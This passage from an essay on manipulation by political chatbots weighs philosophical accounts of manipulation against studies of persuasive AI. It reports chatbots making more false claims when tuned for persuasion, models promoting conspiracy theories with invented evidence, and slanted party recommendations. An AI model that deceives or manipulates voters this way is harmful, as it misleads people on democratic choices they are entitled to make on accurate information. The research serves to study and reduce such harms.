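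The case for the influencer's standard comes from comparing manipulation with lying. Suppose a canvasser quotes the city's estimate of what the cap would save tenants, and the city has made an arithmetic error. She has misinformed the voter, but few people would say she manipulated him. Now suppose another canvasser makes up a study, and a real study happens to have found the same thing. The voter ends up with a true belief, even though the canvasser was trying to trick him.

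On the other hand, the influencer's standard is lenient towards people who can persuade themselves of anything. Under it, a campaign manager who sincerely believes every rumour that helps his side could never manipulate anyone by repeating one. The sincerity of the person who misled a voter also makes no difference to the quality of her decision.

We can try to find out what a human canvasser believed. In version C, the sponsor wrote instructions for the chatbot and never saw its sentence about the invented city. If manipulation requires someone who knows the claim is false, the sponsor hasn't manipulated the voter. The sponsor would have done so if a staff member had read the sentence, looked up the city and left the claim in. That requirement would give sponsors a reason not to read what their chatbots write.

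One could look for the missing knowledge in the model instead. Whether language models have beliefs is disputed, but researchers can test whether a model makes fewer false claims when told to be accurate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o argue for conspiracy theories. Of its main factual claims, 22.8 percent were false when its instructions allowed it to lie, compared with 5.9 percent when it was told to use only accurate arguments.

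GPT-4o must therefore have had enough information to avoid most of its false claims. This weakens the excuse that a sponsor can't influence what a model makes up. It doesn't show that GPT-4o "knew" any particular claim was false, since it may have switched to claims it was more likely to get right.

### Manipulation as carelessness

Klenk argues in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that manipulation is negligent influence, meaning that manipulators choose their method for something other than its ability to reveal reasons to the other person. He thinks philosophers have been wrong to look for an intention to mislead. He compares manipulation to "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true.

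One of Klenk's examples against the trickery account is a politician who makes sexist remarks to provoke his opponents. They become angry, as he planned, and their anger puts off undecided voters. He has manipulated his opponents, but anger is a reasonable response to sexism, so he hasn't led them into a faulty emotion.

Klenk sets two conditions, and an influence that fails either of them is manipulative:

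1. If the method had not revealed reasons to the person, the influencer would have chosen a different one.
2. If the influencer uses the method, it reveals reasons to the person.

A method reveals reasons if it makes the person more likely to do what the reasons support, because she recognises those reasons.

Whether the canvasser who repeats the city's mistaken estimate meets these conditions depends on how we describe her method. If her method is saying that one sentence, she fails both, since a false figure reveals no reason and she used it anyway. But that description would make every honest mistake manipulation, which can't be right. If her method is quoting official figures, she passes, provided that those figures are usually right and she would notice and stop quoting them if they weren't. This broader description fits Klenk's emphasis on care.

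The sponsor of version C fails even on the broader description, because it lets a model make claims that nobody checks. If the model made up half of them, the sponsor would never find out and would carry on in the same way.

But Klenk's account is too broad to be the whole definition. A yard sign with only a candidate's name reveals no reasons, and campaigns put signs up because familiar names win votes. Klenk could accept that this is manipulation, because he thinks manipulation is wrong only where the context calls for giving people reasons. But in politics "manipulation" is already an accusation, and the word would lose its force if it applied to yard signs.

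Carelessness is more useful as an amendment to Mills's definition. Under the amended definition, someone manipulates by presenting bad reasons as good ones while knowing they are bad or not caring whether they are. The honest canvasser is then not a manipulator, and the sponsor no longer has an incentive to avoid checking. The more often chatbots get things wrong, the more careless it is to leave one unchecked.

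### How often persuasive chatbots are wrong

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports large British experiments in which a model with web access rated the accuracy of 466,769 chatbot claims from 0 to 100. On a sample of claims, its ratings agreed closely with professional fact-checkers' ratings (r = 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match). The average rating was 77, so most of what the chatbots wrote was broadly right.

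The most persuasive chatbots were less accurate. In the average set-up, a chatbot made 5.6 fact-checkable claims per conversation, of which 16.0 percent, or about one, were inaccurate. In the set-ups designed for maximum persuasion, it made 22.1, of which 29.7 percent, or between six and seven, were inaccurate.

Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it less accurate. With that instruction, 62 percent of the claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The training that made this version more persuasive than its predecessor also made it 12.5 percentage points less accurate. Choosing replies with a reward model lowered the downloadable models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

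David Rand, who worked on this research, explained the pattern in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. If a chatbot needs a huge number of facts, he said, "you eventually are going to run out of good ones". A chatbot arguing for a rent cap might begin with well-known studies and, by its twentieth claim, cite a city that doesn't exist. Rand doesn't think lies are more compelling than the truth.

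The evidence mostly supports him. Telling one large model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive, though this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the set-ups, chatbots that made more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive than chatbots that made the same total number of claims with fewer inaccuracies. False claims therefore look more like a by-product of making many claims than a cause of persuasion.

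A sponsor can't prevent false claims just by buying the newest or largest model. In one experiment, more than 30 percent of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released over two years earlier. Hackenburg and colleagues used newer models in 2025 and 2026 and found that some were more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less accurate. A sponsor therefore has to test the model it plans to use.

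### Chatbots for the right and for the left

Accuracy also depends on which side a chatbot argues for. In the experiment that Lin and colleagues ran before the 2024 US election, statements for Donald Trump scored 22.5 points lower on a 100-point accuracy scale than statements for Kamala Harris. The gap was two to three points in Canada, where statements for Pierre Poilievre scored lower, and about six points in Poland, where statements for Karol Nawrocki did. In all three countries, the less accurate chatbots argued for the candidate on the right. Chatbots arguing for and against the Massachusetts psychedelics measure were about equally accurate.

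Lin and colleagues also found the American gap in other models. They had 12 other models write an opening reply to a sample of participants, and every one was less accurate when arguing for Trump. The average gap was 49 points, though this probably overstates the gap over a whole conversation. In the original experiment, most errors came in the opening reply, and the gap narrowed as the conversation went on.

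An AI did the fact-checking, so Lin and colleagues checked it for bias. They showed 80 of its verdicts to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans, who on average agreed with each one. That is reassuring, although people who read a confident verdict before giving their own may be inclined to accept it.

A more serious problem is that the scores sometimes measured one-sidedness as well as falsehood. A passage crediting Trump with economic growth scored 25, partly because it left out criticisms of his record. Another passage, which criticised a tax proposal and presented Trump's policies favourably, scored 95 even though the fact-checker called it biased. Selective argument may therefore explain part of the gap, but the gap is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

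*AI chatbots can persuade voters* suggests that the models' knowledge is uneven. If their training text contains more false claims on one side, they will repeat more of them when arguing for that side. The case for one candidate may also rely more on disputed claims, and the experiments can't separate these explanations. Either way, two campaigns that use the same model with the same instructions could mislead their voters at very different rates. A campaign that has reason to expect more false claims from the model than its opponent gets also has more checking to do.

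The commentary also says the errors occurred despite "explicit instructions to remain truthful", but this overstates what the chatbots were told. In the American candidate experiment, the instructions asked for a "fact-based" approach, among other things, but didn't forbid false statements. In the psychedelics experiment, the control group's chatbot, which argued that cats are better than dogs, was explicitly told not to write anything false or inaccurate.

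### Whether people notice

False claims would do less harm if voters could spot them. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate with how strongly people felt that the persuader had "lied or made things up". The correlation was 0.05, so inaccuracy accounted for about a quarter of 1 percent of the variation in how far people felt lied to. Inaccurate claims also did as much as accurate ones to make people feel they had learned a lot.

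The total number of claims explained 89 percent of the differences in persuasion between groups, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 percent (R² = 0.75). If people had discounted the false claims, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor. This comparison is only suggestive, because it uses 13 group averages and the two counts tend to rise together. The correlation with feeling lied to is more direct evidence.

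Voters are not at fault for missing false claims. A claim about rents in another city looks the same whether or not it is true, and a false one may appear among a dozen true ones. The main protection against false claims therefore has to come before voters read them.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Costello and colleagues tested how far a model can move people towards a false belief. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, and they rated their belief again. An automated fact-check rated 91 percent of the theories false and 2 percent true.

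The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. The model raised belief in a theory by 13.6 points when it argued for it and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The gap between these effects could easily be chance. The truth had some advantage in producing large changes of mind. Conversations against a theory moved 16 percent of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent for conversations in favour.

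People rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger, more informative and more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. This may be partly because they had chosen theories they found somewhat plausible, so the other chatbot was telling them they were wrong.

The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o, with OpenAI's safeguards in place, and produced similar results. In the third, the researchers told the same model to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". In the fourth, they tried four newer models and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence.

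| Model arguing for the theory | Change in belief (points) | False claims (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | 26.5 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | 22.8 |
| GPT-4o with the accuracy instruction | +4.6 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6 |

The accuracy instruction cut the effect of arguing for a theory by more than half. In about 15 percent of these conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory and often argued against it, which lowered belief by 14.4 points. When it did argue for the theory, it had 64 percent of the standard model's effect, using mostly true claims. The two models were tested on separately recruited groups, so this comparison is a little less secure than one within a single experiment.

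When GPT-4o argued against a theory, the same instruction made little difference. The model lowered belief by 11.0 points with the instruction and 12.9 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. So an accuracy rule mainly reduces persuasion when the facts are against the sponsor. There are real arguments on both sides of a rent cap, and either campaign could probably adopt the rule without becoming much less persuasive.

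GPT-5.2 went further, even without an instruction to be accurate. When told to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5 percent of conversations and refused in another 15.6 percent. A developer can evidently build a model that resists this use, but ordinary safeguards didn't ensure that Claude, Grok and Gemini would. Safeguards would also be less likely to stop a false claim about rents, because asking a chatbot to support a rent cap is perfectly normal.

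After the first experiment, a second chatbot told the people who had been misled what was false and why. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant in the second experiment was 49 percent sure at the start that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, 99 percent sure after the misleading conversation, and 10 percent sure after the correction. But these corrections came immediately, and few campaigns would send one.

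In the last experiment, people also wrote mock social media posts and rated how likely they would be to share them. Conversations against a theory reduced the proportion who would post in support of it by 23.9 percentage points. Conversations in favour raised that proportion by at most 8.8 points with any model, and even that increase could be due to chance. People may be more careful about what they repeat in public because a false post can embarrass them. That caution would give less protection in an election, because votes are secret.

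### Judging version C

If the standard is what is actually true, version C is clearly manipulation under the trickery account, because it leaves the voter with a false belief about the city. Under Mills's own definition, nobody seems to have manipulated the voter, because nobody knows that the claim is false.

But the voter also has a second false belief. She will naturally assume that someone has checked version C's claims, because it sounds as well informed as the accurate version A. The sponsor knows that nobody has checked them, yet presents them as reliable. That comes close to manipulation even on Mills's terms, and with the amendment about carelessness, it clearly is manipulation. Given the accuracy evidence, ignorance is a poor excuse, particularly when a one-line instruction might remove most of the false claims.

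The verdict changes if the sponsor had good reason to think someone else was checking. A small tenants' group might rely on a software company's assurance that it had tested the chatbot for accuracy. The group would have made an honest mistake, and the company would be to blame if it had no basis for that assurance. Likewise, if the sponsor had checked the chatbot carefully and one false claim had slipped through, the voter would be misinformed but not manipulated.

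The rational-agency account gives a similar answer for different reasons. The voter reasons well from what she reads, but she would drop the invented city as a reason if she knew the facts. Renzo requires an intention to make her respond badly to her reasons, but the sponsor may not intend this. Hanna requires only that the sponsor intentionally use a nonrational means of influence and that this worsen her deliberation. The invented city does worsen it, but a factual claim offered as evidence doesn't look like a nonrational means. On Moti Gorin's stricter view, it is wrong to choose a method for its effect without regard to whether it gives people good grounds. A sponsor does this if it picks its chatbot because it persuades and never asks whether it is accurate.

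The bypass account is less useful here because, as with version B, the voter knows who is arguing and why. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), but knowing a persuader's aim doesn't reveal which of its claims are false. The invented city meets Alan Strudler's condition, since it persuades the voter only while she is unaware that it is invented. But the city's arithmetic error also meets the condition when an honest canvasser repeats it, so the condition doesn't distinguish carelessness from bad luck.

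The sponsor's response to learning of the error is good evidence of whether it cared about accuracy. A campaign that texts voters has their numbers and could have kept the conversations, so it could write to everyone who read the false claim about the city and correct it. The canvasser with the wrong estimate would want to do the same but may not remember which doors she knocked on.

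## One-sided arguments made only of true claims

Everything the sponsor's chatbot writes in version A is accurate, but all of it favours the rent cap, and the chatbot never mentions the worry that caps discourage new building. Whether this is manipulation depends mostly on what the voter has reason to expect. She should expect a campaign to argue for its own side, but she can fairly expect a general chatbot not to argue for one side when she asks it for advice.

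### Rational manipulation

In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) argues that people can manipulate each other using only good arguments. In his example, Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, is discussing abortion with Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that would make Bob wary of her position, but she keeps them to herself because she thinks his wariness would be mistaken.

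Breakey calls this rational manipulation and gives five conditions for it:

1. The persuader is trying to convince someone of a view.
2. She believes that the view is true and justified.
3. She knows some accurate information that the listener might treat as important evidence against it.
4. She deliberately leaves that information out, because she fears it would mislead him.
5. He has no compelling reason to expect her to do this.

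The second condition means Anna is sincere. The definition excludes someone who hides evidence she finds convincing, though she is surely behaving worse than Anna.

Breakey thinks Anna wrongs Bob because he never agreed to let her choose his evidence, and because she substitutes her judgement for his on a question he is entitled to settle for himself. His new belief is also fragile, since he will have no answer ready when he hears the facts she left out from someone else. If Anna is mistaken, she has also lost the chance for Bob to correct her.

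Breakey argues that Bob has no reason to read more widely, since Anna seems to be giving him the whole picture. If Bob's freedom to do so excused Anna, it would excuse lying too, because the victim of a lie could usually have looked up the truth.

The definition allows a persuader to concentrate on her best arguments and to leave things out when time is short. Lack of time no longer applies as an excuse in a long conversation, and it would be a weak one for a chatbot that can write 300 words in a second.

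### When everyone expects advocacy

The fifth condition exempts open advocates. Jurors know that the rules keep some evidence from them, and shoppers know that a salesperson won't recommend the shop next door. Breakey puts politicians in the same group. They still shouldn't lie, but people expect them to present only the evidence for their side and can look elsewhere for the rest.

An advocate argues for a side, and the listener knows which one, while an adviser helps the listener decide. A campaign's chatbot is an advocate. A general assistant is an adviser when a voter asks it how to vote, and companies encourage voters to see it that way. OpenAI, for example, pointed Javaid to a page promising to keep ChatGPT's answers "politically neutral".

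Some cases are less clear, such as Breakey's examples of newspaper columnists with a known slant and a best friend who sells cars. The Wisconsin chatbot is another, because a campaign group was behind it but it called itself "a virtual assistant", which suggests an adviser. Version A avoids the problem by naming its campaign at the start.

But people may not allow for a chatbot's partiality as much as the exception requires. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the chatbot was about half as persuasive when people had seen its instructions, even though the researchers had told everyone it belonged to a campaign. A sponsor who relies on the exception should therefore remind voters whose side the chatbot is on during the conversation as well as at the start.

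### Six true sentences

Suppose a voter reads these six sentences about the rent cap, and all of them are true in her city:

1. The measure would limit increases in a tenant's rent to 4 percent a year.
2. Rents in the city rose by 7 percent last year.
3. If they rise as much again, the cap will save a tenant who now pays $1,500 a month $45 a month.
4. Tenants would know a year ahead the most their landlord could charge.
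5. Six in ten households in the city rent their homes.
6. Landlords could still set any rent they liked for a new tenant.

Suppose also that the city's housing office expects builders to finish 300 fewer flats over five years if the measure passes, and that nobody tells her this.

Before reading the sentences, she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the cap has a serious drawback. If they come from an assistant she has asked for advice, she expects it to mention a serious drawback nine times out of ten when there is one. It mentions none, so her estimate falls to (0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1), or about 9 percent. If they come from the campaign, she expects it to keep quiet about drawbacks whether or not there are any, so her estimate stays at 50 percent.

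The six sentences give her the same reasons for the cap in both cases, but only the assistant also leaves her nearly certain that the cap has no serious drawback. That belief is false, even though she inferred it sensibly and her adviser told her nothing untrue.

The role depends on what the user asks for as well as on who runs the chatbot. If she had asked the assistant for the best arguments for the cap, the same six sentences would have been a fair answer.

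Listing three points on each side is also not enough to make an adviser fair. Most academic economists reject the view that rent control is beneficial, which is why DiGiuseppe and Robison could use that view as one of the misconceptions in their study. A voter who read three arguments each way, but wasn't told that most economists reject this view, would think expert opinion was evenly split.

An adviser can tilt a decision even if it includes all the relevant facts. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 model set-ups six invented facts about a decision, three in favour and three against, and asked for a short summary to help someone decide. They then repeated the request on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as getting more people to enrol. With the goal added, the models tended to put favourable facts earlier and to describe the facts in friendlier terms, for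 instance by changing a maximum cost of $8,900 to "just $8,900". They hardly ever dropped the unwelcome facts. Even in the most affected model, the balance of facts shifted by the equivalent of only about one fact in every eleven summaries.

On Breakey's definition, putting the good news first is rational manipulation only if the aim is to keep people from noticing the rest. That seems right for an advocate but too lenient for an adviser, because people reasonably take the order and tone of an adviser's points as a guide to what matters.

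### Chatbots as voting advisers

Voters mostly seem to want an adviser. In a poll reported by the newsletter Anchor Change, people who had used AI for political information, or might, most often wanted it to summarise news or political topics (44 percent) or check claims (43 percent). Just before the US midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that some chatbots go further and recommend candidates.

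The most detailed test of such recommendations, *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026), used survey answers from 6,022 people who voted in Germany's 2025 federal election. Each person had given a position from 1 to 11 on taxes and spending, immigration and climate change, and had rated each issue's importance from 1 to 5. Google's Gemini 3 Flash picked a party for each voter using only these answers.

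The researchers then measured how far each voter was from each party, using experts' estimates of where the parties stood:

distance = sum over the three issues of (importance × gap between voter and party)

If a voter is at 9 on immigration and a party is at 7, they are 2 apart, and if the voter rates the issue 5 for importance, the weighted distance is 5 × 2, or 10. The best match is the party with the smallest total distance across all issues. Online questionnaires that match voters with parties, such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, work similarly.

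Just over half of the voters would have been closer to Gemini's choice than to the party they voted for, and about 12 percent would have been further away. The gains were largest among people with little education or interest in politics, who seldom use the questionnaires. So the advice would have helped many of the people who most need it, at least on these three issues.

But Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29 percent of voters, although the formula ranked it closest for only about 20 percent. It recommended the left-wing party Die Linke to under 2 percent, compared with the formula's 5 percent. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whose best match was another party on the right. Atkinson and Saproza can't say why. Gemini may have placed the parties differently from the experts, or it may have processed more text about the AfD. A voter can look up a questionnaire's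 formula and disagree with it, but she can't see why Gemini recommended the AfD to her.

Dutch chatbots' recommendations were more lopsided. Before the October 2025 election, the country's data protection regulator compared four chatbots with established questionnaires. The University of Amsterdam (2025) reports that the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA came top in more than 56 percent of cases, and in over 80 percent for one chatbot. Some other parties almost never appeared, even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly. Because the PVV is far-right and GroenLinks-PvdA is left-wing, a test for left or right bias alone might have missed the problem.

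American evidence is harder to interpret. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes an audit by the company Forum AI, in which 90 percent of the answers four chatbots gave about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Because that figure combines three faults, it doesn't show how many answers favoured a side. MIT researchers told Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, that it was too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias, though one of them, Adam Berinsky, said voters should be wary of treating AI as neutral.

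The political scientist Yamil Velez partly defends chatbots in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He argues that we should compare them with what people would otherwise do, since most voters won't spend hours at the county clerk's office. He also thinks chatbots are getting more accurate, although they probably favour more vocal candidates.

A good adviser can deal with that last problem by saying what it doesn't know. When the West Virginia voter in Javaid's report asked about immigration, ChatGPT listed Senator Shelley Moore Capito's positions. It said it had found less from her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson, and had not assumed that she held the usual Democratic views. The voter still heard more about one candidate than the other, but he knew why and could allow for it.

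None of these slants is known to be deliberate. The Dutch regulator called the bias clear but "not deliberately" produced, according to International IDEA, an organisation that supports democracy. Breakey's definition of rational manipulation requires intent, so an unintended slant doesn't meet it. But the point about carelessness from version C still applies. A company that promises neutral answers without testing for slant presents its advice as more reliable than it has reason to believe.

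### Training a model to treat both sides alike

Slant is hard to see in a single answer, which may look reasonable until one reads the answer to the same question about the other side. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) measure slant by pairing topics from opposite sides of politics, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan, asking a model to argue for and against each, and comparing the answers. In one pair, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 listed many harms when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered a narrower critique.

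Another model then scores the answers in two ways. Sentiment consistency measures whether the two answers in a pair use similar rhetoric, checked against 38 techniques such as adding caveats for only one side. Helpfulness consistency measures whether each answer substantively addresses the request. Both are necessary because a model could score perfectly on the first by hedging everything, or on the second by adopting whatever slant the user asked for.

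Phan and colleagues used these ideas to train Qwen3-14B, a small downloadable model, on roughly 500 prompts of each kind. For the sentiment prompts, they used AI to write a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample answer. A judge model placed each new answer between the two on a scale from 1 to 5, and the reward was highest at 3. They multiplied this reward by a helpfulness reward, rather than adding them, so that a balanced but empty answer or refusal earned nothing.

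| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

The trained model beat every leading model in the test, and the judge that did the final scoring was not the one used in training. So companies have no good technical excuse for ignoring slant, though a lot of it still remains at 61.5 percent.

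The scores are weaker evidence about voting advice than they seem. Helpfulness consistency is an average over all answers, so a middling score could come from a model that is equally mediocre for both sides or from one that helps only one side. More importantly, the prompts are requests to take a side, so they test whether the model is an equally good advocate for everyone. A model could pass without ever mentioning a drawback unprompted to a voter who asked a neutral question. Equal treatment can even mislead voters if the evidence against one policy is much stronger than the evidence against its rival.

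### Do opposing advocates fill in the gaps?

A defender of version A could say that the landlords' association will tell voters about new building, just as opposing lawyers tell a jury what the other side left out. This argument holds only if voters hear both sides and the advocates are about equally skilled.

Few voters are likely to talk to both chatbots. In Wisconsin, about 1 percent of the people texted replied. If the landlords' association ran its own chatbot with the same reply rate, and replies to the two were independent, one in a hundred of the voters who talked to version A would also talk to the association's chatbot. People who answer one political text are probably more likely to answer another, but even if they were 20 times as likely, four out of five would talk only to version A. They might still see the other side's case in a leaflet or the news, but there seem to be no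 published figures on how often that happens.

The advocates may not be equally able either. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a campaign with the most capable AI could beat rivals who have a stronger case. Timing matters too, because a conversation's effect fades. In the earlier British experiments, about 40 percent of it was left after a month. If two equally good chatbots each move a voter 7 points in opposite directions, one a month before the vote and the other on the last day, the first effect will have shrunk to 2.8 points by the vote, leaving the second side ahead by 4.2.

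Hearing both sides may well help people judge better. The closest test is in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), where people chose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, one true and one false. In one version, people then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite answers, with three short turns each. The share who chose correctly rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. In another, people could question a single AI that argued for one answer, sometimes the wrong one. Their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be chance.

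This is encouraging, but it isn't strong evidence that two advocates are better than one. The debate group started out less accurate, so it had more room to improve. The final scores differ by only about nine points, which could also be chance, because the researchers split 507 people across five experiments. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier study, made a similar comparison and supports the idea that debate helps with judging such claims.

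Both studies used factual claims, and the debaters in each came from the same model, so neither side had better technology. A ballot measure has no official right answer, so researchers can't score voters against one. They could instead have voters talk to one campaign's chatbot or to both campaigns' chatbots, then ask them for the best argument against their own choice.

The defence from competition is therefore a good argument for putting opposing chatbots side by side, where a voter reads both and each can answer the other. It does little to justify version A on its own. But version A doesn't need that defence if the voter knows she is hearing one side, because she can then decide for herself whether to look for the other.

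### Judging version A

Version A is legitimate on the rational-agency account because it persuades the voter with accurate reasons that bear on her choice, and she has what she needs to judge how much its omissions matter. Gorin's medical researcher also told only the truth, but his patients had no reason to expect a sales pitch from him. He also didn't tell them that "twice as long" meant two months instead of one, and without that fact they couldn't properly understand his main claim.

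That second fault would be manipulation even in an open advocate. Suppose the city forecasts that rents will rise by only 3 percent next year. The third of the six sentences would still be true, because it begins with "if", but the cap would save the tenant nothing that year. A voter who allows for a campaign's partiality expects it to leave out opposing arguments, but she still trusts that its own figures aren't misleading. Version A may therefore omit the worry about new building, but not a forecast that makes its promised saving unlikely.

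On the bypass account, version A doesn't hide its aim or method. The voter doesn't know about the housing worry, but she knows that a campaign probably wouldn't mention one, and she could probably find it with a short search. Strudler's condition is harder to apply, because learning about the worry might change her mind. But any argument can lose force when someone hears a good reply. The relevant test is whether version A would still persuade her if she kept in mind that it was one-sided, and it would probably keep much of its effect.

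The trickery account gives the same answer as long as version A is not presented as complete. If it were presented as "everything you need to know about the measure", that would encourage her to assume, as she would with an adviser, that it left out nothing important, and she would form the false belief described in the worked example.

A leaflet can leave out what the housing office expects, but a chatbot can't simply do the same, because the voter may ask it directly whether the cap would reduce new building. An honest chatbot could tell her what the office expects and then argue that the savings are worth it. It could also reply that it only makes the case for the measure and suggest where she might read the other side. If it changed the subject to her rent or told her there was nothing to worry about, it would no longer be version A.

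## Fear, guilt and social pressure

Version E of the rent-cap chatbot openly asks the voter to picture her elderly neighbour losing her home, and to imagine knowing that she herself could have prevented it. Most people would call this a guilt trip, a standard example of manipulation, but none of the three accounts easily explains why guilt trips are manipulative.

Of the accounts of manipulation, the bypass account fits guilt trips and peer pressure least well, because these tactics are usually easy to notice. When teenagers urge a friend to smoke, he can see what they want.

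The trickery account of manipulation explains guilt trips better than it explains peer pressure. Its defenders can argue that a guilt trip tricks people into feeling guiltier than they should. But if a teenager's friends really will think less of him for refusing to go along, he has no false belief, and his worry about losing their respect fits the facts.

On the rational-agency account, the friends' disapproval is a real disadvantage of refusing to smoke, and so in one sense a reason to smoke. Someone who considers it and gives in may be reasoning quite well. The account works better for voting. If a voter's friends would be angry with her for opposing the rent cap, she has a reason to tell them she supports it, but their anger is no evidence that the cap is a good policy.

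### Manipulation as pressure

The pressure account of manipulation starts from cases that fall between persuasion and coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces an early version to Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, who wrote about medical consent in 1986. In their example, a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced he needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. The patient could have refused, so the doctor hasn't coerced him, but refusing would have been difficult and awkward. Faden, Beauchamp and King call such cases manipulation.

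Joel Feinberg places ways of influencing people on a spectrum of force. Compulsion is at one end, simple requests are at the other, and manipulation is towards the milder end, next to persuasion. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver suggest that coercion begins when the incentives are so strong that we couldn't reasonably expect any rational person to resist them.

Most of these writers claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate someone, so they don't have to explain version C, which misleads the voter with an invented city but doesn't pressure her.

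The account is too broad if it treats all pressure as manipulation. A tenants' group that tells its members it is counting on their votes puts some pressure on them, but few people would object. In 1978 Joel Rudinow proposed a narrower view, on which pressure is manipulative only if it targets a supposed weakness that will leave the person unable to resist. On that view, the tenants' group would not be manipulating its members, but a campaign would be manipulating a voter if it knew she was lonely and had its chatbot hint that it would stop being her friend if she voted no.

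Most voters would find a chatbot easier to refuse than a doctor, because they can close the conversation and forget it, while a patient will need the doctor again. A chatbot that pressures a voter therefore has to rely mainly on the voter's conscience or on pressure from other people.

Suppose a campaign's chatbot tells a tenant, truthfully, that most of her neighbours support a rent cap. That gives her a little evidence, since people in similar flats may have similar interests. But if the chatbot asks how she will vote and offers to pass her answer on to the tenants' association, she faces disapproval if she says she will vote against the cap. The secret ballot protects voters from this kind of pressure, and a campaign can weaken that protection by collecting and sharing what people tell its chatbot.

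### Noggle's mistake account

Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers more cases, but it doesn't explain why we use the same word for two such different things. Noggle proposes in *Manipulation* (2025) that both work by getting people to make mistakes. Someone who falls for a trick adopts a faulty mental state, while someone who gives in to manipulative pressure acts against their own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia. For example, a parent who thinks a child shouldn't have a phone might buy one to stop the nagging.

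On this view, version E could manipulate the voter in two ways. It could convince her that voting no would be wrong when it wouldn't be. Or it could get her to vote yes because she couldn't bear to think about her neighbour, even though she still thought no was the better vote.

In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, Noggle claims that manipulative pressure works only when people act akratically, that is, against their better judgement. This is doubtful, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether it will prove convincing. A patient may sensibly decide that a good relationship with his doctor is worth taking a drug he has doubts about. He then follows his better judgement and makes no mistake, yet the doctor still seems to have manipulated him. Noggle could reply that the doctor merely drove a hard bargain, but then he would have to give up one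 of the original examples of manipulative pressure.

Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book the encyclopedia cites, doubts that any definition of manipulation will work. He thinks an influence is more manipulative the more closely it resembles operating a person like a machine. In his view, exploiting someone's vulnerabilities makes an influence more manipulative, and so does hiding it. Version E would then fall in the middle, because it plays on the voter's conscience but does so openly. His account may match how people use the word, but it does little to help a sponsor decide whether to run version E.

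Noggle's account is useful for analysing political speech, even if it doesn't cover every case. It distinguishes changing a voter's judgement from getting her to act against it, and researchers can measure both.

### When fear and guilt fit the facts

An emotion is fitting if it suits the situation in kind and strength, a standard Noggle (1996) applied to emotions generally in *Manipulative Actions*. Fear is fitting when the danger is real and the fear is roughly in proportion to it.

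Suppose 2 in every 100 elderly tenants in the city had to leave their homes last year because they couldn't afford a rent increase. The housing office expects the rent cap to halve that number. If the neighbour's risk is average, her chance of having to move within a year is 2 percent without the cap and 1 percent with it.

A chatbot could give the voter these figures and add that her neighbour might be one of the two. That would probably worry her, and it should. At the same rates, the neighbour's risk over ten years would be about 18 percent without the cap (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and about 10 percent with it (1 − 0.99¹⁰), which is serious either way for someone who may find it hard to start again elsewhere.

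Version E describes the neighbour's boxes on the pavement and asks the voter to imagine the neighbour's face, without giving any figures. No sentence is false, but the voter may come away feeling that the neighbour will probably lose her home soon unless the cap passes, and that the cap would make her safe. The danger is real, though the voter's fear is then out of proportion to it. One way to check is to show the voter the figures afterwards. If most of the fear disappears, it probably didn't fit the facts.

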